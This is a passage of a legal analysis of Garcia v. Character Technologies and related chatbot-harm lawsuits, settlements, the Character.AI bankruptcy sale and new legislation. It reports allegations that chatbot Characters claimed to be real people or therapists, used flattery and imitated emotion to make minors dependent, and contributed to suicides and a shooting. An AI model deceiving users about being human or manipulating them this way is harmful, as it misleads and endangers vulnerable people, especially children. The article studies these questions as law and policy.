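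For the deceptive practices claim, Garcia had to show that a deceptive act caused actual damage and that Sewell was a victim of it. She pointed to Characters that insisted they were real people and others that claimed to be therapists with expertise in particular treatments. The judge noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that Sewell believed the therapists were licensed, but the claim survived because Garcia had alleged that he believed the Characters were real. Goldman replied that a Character's statements are part of the entertainment, not marketing. This is persuasive when the user knows it is a game, but much less so when a 14-year-old sincerely asks whether he is talking to a person. Unlike the Characters that claimed to be human, the company's marketing identified them as AIs. According to the original complaint, it advertised "AIs that feel alive".

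The unjust enrichment claim concerned Sewell's subscription fees and his data. The company said he had received the premium features in return. Judge Conway was not ready to say that access to the app was "adequate" compensation for his data, or that the user agreement covered the data at all. Goldman pointed out that courts in contract cases don't normally ask whether a bargain was a good one. He also warned that the theory would upend privacy law, because almost every company keeps customer data and uses it to encourage repeat business. His warning matters less if the case is about children, because Garcia had disaffirmed any contract her son made as a minor, and adult customers generally can't disaffirm theirs.

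Only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed, for two reasons. Florida courts require outrageous conduct, which typically means offensive physical contact, and all of Sewell's interactions were through electronic devices. The conduct was also directed at Sewell, not at his mother, and she was not present when it happened. Goldman questioned why the judge separated mother and son when Garcia was also suing on behalf of her son's estate. He has a point, because the second reason defeats only the claim for Garcia's own distress, although the first, if correct, defeats the estate's claim as well.

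### Google as a supplier of parts

Google could be liable as a supplier if its component was itself defective. If the defect came from integrating the component into the app, Garcia also had to show that Google substantially participated in the integration.

Garcia first had to identify a component that Google had supplied. Judge Conway said it would not be enough if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. She compared this with a case in which generic drug makers had copied a brand-name drug's label, which did not make the brand-name companies component suppliers. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to Character.AI, and that the model was first built at Google. She alleged that the model was defective because its human-like quality led Sewell to read too much into its words.

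Garcia argued that Google had helped integrate the model by supplying cloud services and chips, without which the app could not have existed. Accepting this argument is the weakest step in the judge's reasoning. Running a model requires computing power, but providing it is different from helping to design the product that the model goes into. The judge herself cited a case in which the court found that designing car seats together with the carmaker Saturn was not substantial participation. Designing a seat for a particular car seems closer to integration than renting out chips does.

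Goldman feared that the ruling could make any company that licenses an LLM strictly liable for whatever other developers build with it, and that model-makers would stop licensing their models as a result. The requirement of substantial participation gives them some protection, because a company that supplies a model without defects and leaves the product's design to others should not be liable. But a company that supplies a defective component is liable even if it did not participate in the design, and nearly every LLM would be defective if sounding human counts as a defect.

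### Google as an accomplice

To state a claim for aiding and abetting, Garcia had to allege that Google actually knew of Character Technologies' wrongdoing and substantially assisted it. Ignoring warning signs, even recklessly, is not enough.

Google argued that aiding-and-abetting liability could never apply to strict liability, because a maker can be strictly liable without knowing about a defect. Judge Conway rejected the argument. A plaintiff can still try to prove that the helper knew of the defect, even though she may not need to prove that the maker did.

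The main obstacle to holding Google liable for assisting Character Technologies was *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding the group. The Supreme Court ruled for the companies, which had let the group use their platforms like everyone else. Judge Conway distinguished the case because Google's cloud services were available only to sophisticated customers and Google had tailored them to Character Technologies' needs. That difference is limited, since tailoring a service makes the help more substantial but doesn't show that the supplier meant to help with anything wrongful.

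Google denied having any control over Character Technologies or knowledge about its AI. Garcia answered that Google was in effect a co-manufacturer, and that the parties disputed whether the two companies had dealt at arm's length. Some later summaries make the ruling sound like a finding against Google. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, lists "Google aided and abetted" among the rulings, though he also explains that the judge was assessing only the pleadings.

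### What the LaMDA warnings could prove

Garcia's evidence of what Google knew came mostly from Google's research on its own models. Judge Conway compared it with *Perlman v. Wells Fargo* (2014), in which a court inferred that a bank knew about a customer's Ponzi scheme. But the bank's fraud investigator had looked into that customer's own accounts, while Google's research concerned LaMDA and similar models, and much of it predated Character Technologies.

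Garcia's lawyers later added a sworn declaration by Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team. The declaration is attached to Garcia's Senate testimony. In 2020 Gebru co-wrote a paper warning that systems which believably mimic humans "bring risk of extreme harms". Google fired her that December, by her account after she refused to take her name off the paper unless the company explained why she should. The lawyers also cited a 2022 paper on LaMDA, co-written by Shazeer, that discussed the need for guardrails against "harmful suggestions".

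These documents are good evidence that the danger was foreseeable, which helps the negligence claim. They are weaker evidence of what Google knew about Character.AI. Gebru believed her paper had contributed to "widespread recognition" of the dangers of LLMs, but general awareness of a risk is more like a warning than knowledge of a particular defect. Google may also have thought, as Goldman suggested, that it or Character Technologies had since dealt with the problem.

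Garcia's best answer would be that the app's makers never tried to remove the quality that worried Google's researchers, because sounding human was the point of the app. Anyone at Google could have seen this by opening it. But she would still have needed evidence that someone there did see it and understood that Character Technologies was giving children a defective product. Emails or reports from the time of the cloud deal would have been stronger evidence than anything written about LaMDA.

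### The founders

If Garcia proved her alter-ego theory, the court could treat the company's dealings with Florida as the founders' own. Shazeer later objected that the theory applies only when the company itself is based in Florida, which Character Technologies was not. Garcia's lawyers disputed that reading and also argued that a court can hear claims against an executive who personally directs wrongful conduct at people in its state, even if the company is not the executive's alter ego.

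### The missing defence

Garcia had also prepared for a defence under Section 230, the statute that protects online services from liability for what their users post. In her original complaint, she stated that Character.AI "does not operate through the exchange of third-party content" and called it an "information content provider", the statute's term for whoever creates or develops content.

The defendants appear not to have raised Section 230 in their motions to dismiss. Judge Conway addressed their arguments without mentioning it, and Calvert did not include it among the company's main arguments. They could still have raised it in their answers to the complaint, which were due in June 2025.

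The defence would have been difficult to make because Garcia's case was mainly about the chatbot's replies. To claim immunity for those, the company would have had to argue that someone else had provided words its own model generated. Users did write parts of many Characters, including their greetings and descriptions, and the company could have called that material third-party content.

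## How the case ended and where its questions went

Character Technologies and Google asked Judge Conway to allow an interlocutory appeal of the May 2025 order, meaning an appeal before the case is over. They had to ask because, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case.

### The appeal that never happened

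The federal statute on these appeals, 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b), allows them only if the ruling involves a controlling question of law, there is substantial ground for disagreement about the answer, and an immediate appeal has a real prospect of ending the litigation sooner. The trial judge has to certify in writing that all three conditions are met, and the appeals court can still decline the case. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, reads the first condition narrowly. In *McFarlin v. Conseco Services* (2004), it said the question should be an abstract legal one that it can answer without studying the record.

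The companies had a good argument on the second condition, because the question was new and commentators disagreed about it. FIRE was among the outside groups that wanted to support them. In early July 2025 the judge denied all four requests to file outside briefs, finding that they would not help her decide whether to allow an appeal, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). In much of its brief, FIRE argued that chatbot output is speech, but the judge had to decide only whether an appeals court should take up that question now.

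A week later the judge also refused to allow an immediate appeal. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) gives her two reasons: the case would go forward even if the companies won on appeal, and the Eleventh Circuit would have to analyse Garcia's factual allegations.

The first reason seems to conflict with the companies' position that the First Amendment barred every claim. But even after ruling that the output was speech, a court would have had to decide how much protection it deserved, and whether claims about age checks and reporting tools concerned speech at all, before accepting that position. The second reason follows from the order itself, because Judge Conway had declined to call the output speech "at this stage" and could hardly certify that the answer did not depend on facts. That reason will not convince anyone who, like FIRE, thinks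 the question is purely legal.

The case therefore stayed in Orlando, where Garcia had filed a second amended complaint on 1 July. No appeals court reviewed the May 2025 order.

### The settlement and the dismissal

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that, after mediation, they had agreed in principle to settle. JURIST reported that the companies had also agreed to settle parallel suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The Colorado case concerned a 13-year-old girl who had died by suicide. In the Texas case, two parents had sued on behalf of their children, using many of the same legal theories as Garcia. According to Legal Newsline, the Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm that represented Garcia, said that by 13 January it had settled every claim it had filed against Character Technologies, its founders and Google over harm to children.

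The parties did not disclose the terms. In February an Orlando law firm asked the court for a share of the settlement and complained that it had not been kept informed about the deal. The judge ordered the firm to produce documents supporting its claim, Law360 reported.

The court had given the parties 90 days, but finishing the settlement took nine months, probably because many other claimants were involved. The docket survey *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) cites a notice in the New York case that described a "global settlement" between the same defendants and "numerous claimants". A California probate court approved it in July 2026, and a referee approved the individual settlements on 11 October. Four days later, according to Moen, the plaintiffs in *Garcia* filed a notice of voluntary dismissal with prejudice, which bars them from bringing the same claims again. The Texas case ended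 the same way on 21 October.

The settlement is poor evidence of who would have won. A company may pay to avoid a jury trial over a child's death even if it expects to win, and Garcia had reason to accept because causation would have been hard to prove.

### Limits on minors and the bankruptcy

The app had changed considerably by then. On 29 October 2025 Character Technologies announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with Characters by 25 November. The company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than its competitors' measures (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The change went further than the age check Garcia had said was missing, but it would not have helped her much at trial, because federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove a product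 was defective.

On 12 October 2026, a day after the referee's approval, the company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 11, which lets a business keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) cites both the lawsuits over minors' deaths and the company's trouble earning revenue. Bankruptcy normally freezes private suits against a company and turns the people suing it into creditors, so a family that had not yet settled would have been in a much weaker position. The settlement terms are secret, so it is unclear whether the families had been paid by then. Google was also part of the settlement and could afford to pay.

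Disney opened the bidding with $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company held. Disney's bid did not include the app, so the company put it up for auction with its brand, AI models and user accounts. The Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) set the auction for 1 December.

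On 14 October the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice asking for privacy and safety protections in any sale. They were concerned that a buyer could reverse the limits on minors because those limits were voluntary (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The states set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its data. According to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026), the company's draft sale contract contained none of them, although the court could still add protections when it approved a sale.

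By the end of November, the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia. At that point the company had a $10 million bid from a firm formed the day before, and the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported the bid and the number of minors' accounts involved.

The auction brought a higher price and different commitments. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI Team, 2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winner, with a bid of "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration". Character.AI did not say how much of that was cash. Disney got its licence for $20 million. Smirks and Pangs plans to keep the app running, and adult users will keep their Characters and chat histories. Character.AI said it would not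 transfer under-18 accounts or any associated data.

That promise answers the states' most urgent objection, but it protects only the minors whom the company has identified as minors, and Garcia's complaint was partly that the company did not check. It also does not cover what the models may have learned from children's conversations. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) had urged the court to pause the sale until it knew how the company built the models, because the company might have used data it had no right to collect. Garcia had raised the same concern in 2024, when she asked for a court order to delete such models.

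As of 5 December 2026, both sales needed the bankruptcy court's approval. Judge Brendan Shannon was due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sales around the end of the month.

### The order's weight as precedent

A federal trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, or even the same judge in a later case. Other judges may follow the May 2025 order if they find it persuasive, but Judge Conway wrote it before either side had presented evidence, and no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

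The judge applied Florida law in deciding whether the app was a product, and Florida's own courts are free to read that law differently. A plaintiff elsewhere can still cite her distinction between defects in an app and the ideas expressed in it. She did not decide the speech question, so her ruling gives later courts less to follow there. They could still adopt her view that a company must explain why its chatbot's output is expressive, not just compare it to a video game.

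Moen described the Garcia ruling as the only substantive one among the chatbot-harm cases he had reviewed by 25 October 2026. No later ruling against OpenAI, or against Google over its Gemini chatbot, appears to have decided whether chatbot output is speech or whether a chatbot is a product.

Procedure explains much of the delay. The largest group of cases is in California's state courts, where families allege that ChatGPT contributed to suicides and other harm. The group includes *Raine v. OpenAI*, brought by the parents of a 16-year-old boy. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 of the suits and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). His *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) also put on hold challenges to the complaints, which would give a court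 its first chance to address the questions that Judge Conway faced. The litigation was still growing on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) profiled a Lebanese father who had joined it after his 15-year-old son died.

*Lyons v. OpenAI*, a federal case in California, concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT contributed to both deaths, and a separate state case covers the mother's death. Judge Richard Seeborg has ruled only on timing. In April 2026 he refused to pause the federal suit because he doubted that the state proceedings would resolve everything in it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The suit includes strict liability and negligence claims, so the product question may come up there.

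Another judge may find the most natural use for the *Garcia* order in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported. A ruling would probably have to address the same Florida law on duty of care, and an appeal would go to the Eleventh Circuit. But the facts are quite different from those in *Garcia*, because the widow's husband never used the chatbot and his death resulted from another person's crime.

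Defamation cases have moved faster. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false statements by Google's AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Like *Walters*, the case is about false statements, so it offers little guidance on *Garcia*.

### A ruling on social media feeds

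The closest later ruling on the speech question concerns social media. California's SB 976 restricts "addictive feeds", meaning feeds of posts selected using information about the user. A company that knows a user is a minor needs a parent's consent before showing the child such a feed. TikTok, Meta and YouTube asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to stop the state from enforcing these rules against them, arguing that their feeds express a message. Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026. His *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) says the companies had failed to show "at this stage of litigation" that their feeds were expressive.

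All three companies had described their message as some version of "we think you will find this interesting". Judge Davila replied that they had made no such judgment, because their algorithms predicted what would keep each user engaged, and so a feed was "merely a mirror" of the user's perceived interests. The companies pointed out that their employees made choices when building the systems, such as deciding to maximise engagement, but he found this unpersuasive. He also considered the users' right to receive information, and still denied the request.

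This reasoning supports Garcia's side in two ways. Like Judge Conway, Judge Davila required the companies to show that their activity was expressive. He also took up the doubt Justice Barrett had raised in *Moody* and rejected an argument much like the one CDT and EFF had made about the human choices behind a chatbot. If choosing to maximise engagement does not make a feed expressive, it is hard to see why it would make a chatbot's replies expressive.

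But Judge Davila's reasoning does not apply easily to chatbots. He stressed that the algorithms worked without understanding the posts they recommended. An LLM's reply depends on the meaning of what the user wrote, and its developers train it to prefer some kinds of answers over others. The law also regulated only how platforms selected posts, while in Garcia's case the words were part of the alleged harm. Davila's ruling is also preliminary, and the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from his court, has said that the Supreme Court has not settled when an algorithmic feed is expressive.

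### Why the states sued over deception

State attorneys general have taken a different route from Garcia's. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, although each state filed in its own courts (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). No court had ruled on any of the state suits by late October, according to Moen.

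The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. One example is the company's age rating for its app, which was 12 and up in one place and 13 and up in another. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent.

These claims could avoid several difficulties in *Garcia*. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so a state that sues over a safety promise need not settle whether the chatbot's own words are speech. Consumer-protection law covers services as well as goods, so the state also need not argue over whether the chatbot is a product. Causation was the most vulnerable part of Garcia's case, and a state can often obtain penalties and a court order without proving that the product caused a particular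 death.

This advantage is smaller for claims that go beyond what OpenAI said about itself. To prove that a safety promise was false, the states will need to show what ChatGPT told people, and OpenAI can answer that a vague promise of safety is not a factual claim. The accusation about flattery and imitated emotion resembles Garcia's complaint about human mannerisms, so OpenAI could raise the same First Amendment defence. Penalties go to the state, so a family seeking compensation would usually still need its own claim.

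States have also sued Character Technologies, first Kentucky and then Pennsylvania in May 2026, according to *AI Chatbot Lawsuits*, the law firm Morgan & Morgan's guide for prospective clients. Bankruptcy generally does not stop a state from enforcing its consumer-protection laws, but it restricts the state's ability to collect money.

### Legislation

Legislators could answer some of these questions without waiting for the courts. Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025, describing a product built to seem human and to hold children's attention by "supplanting the actual human relationships" in their lives (Garcia, 2025).

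Later that month Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when a defective one causes harm. Future plaintiffs would no longer have to argue over whether an app is a product or a service. Defendants could still raise a First Amendment defence, because Congress cannot reduce constitutional protection by calling something a product.

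John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, opposes strict liability for AI. JURIST quotes his argument that strict liability could leave society worse off by discouraging systems whose benefits are large but less visible than the harm in a particular case. This is a serious objection to making developers pay for every injury involving a general-purpose chatbot, but it is less persuasive against liability for a missing age check, which a company can add without withdrawing the product.

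California has regulated the design of companion chatbots directly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for conversations about suicide or self-harm, such as referring the user to a crisis line. They must also remind minors every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, as Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reported. People injured by a violation can sue.

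Under the law, a family in Garcia's position can cite a specific duty instead of arguing more generally about what a careful company would have done. But the reminder addresses only part of what Garcia alleged. She also alleged that the app's existing disclaimer had not stopped her son from believing that the Daenerys Character was real.
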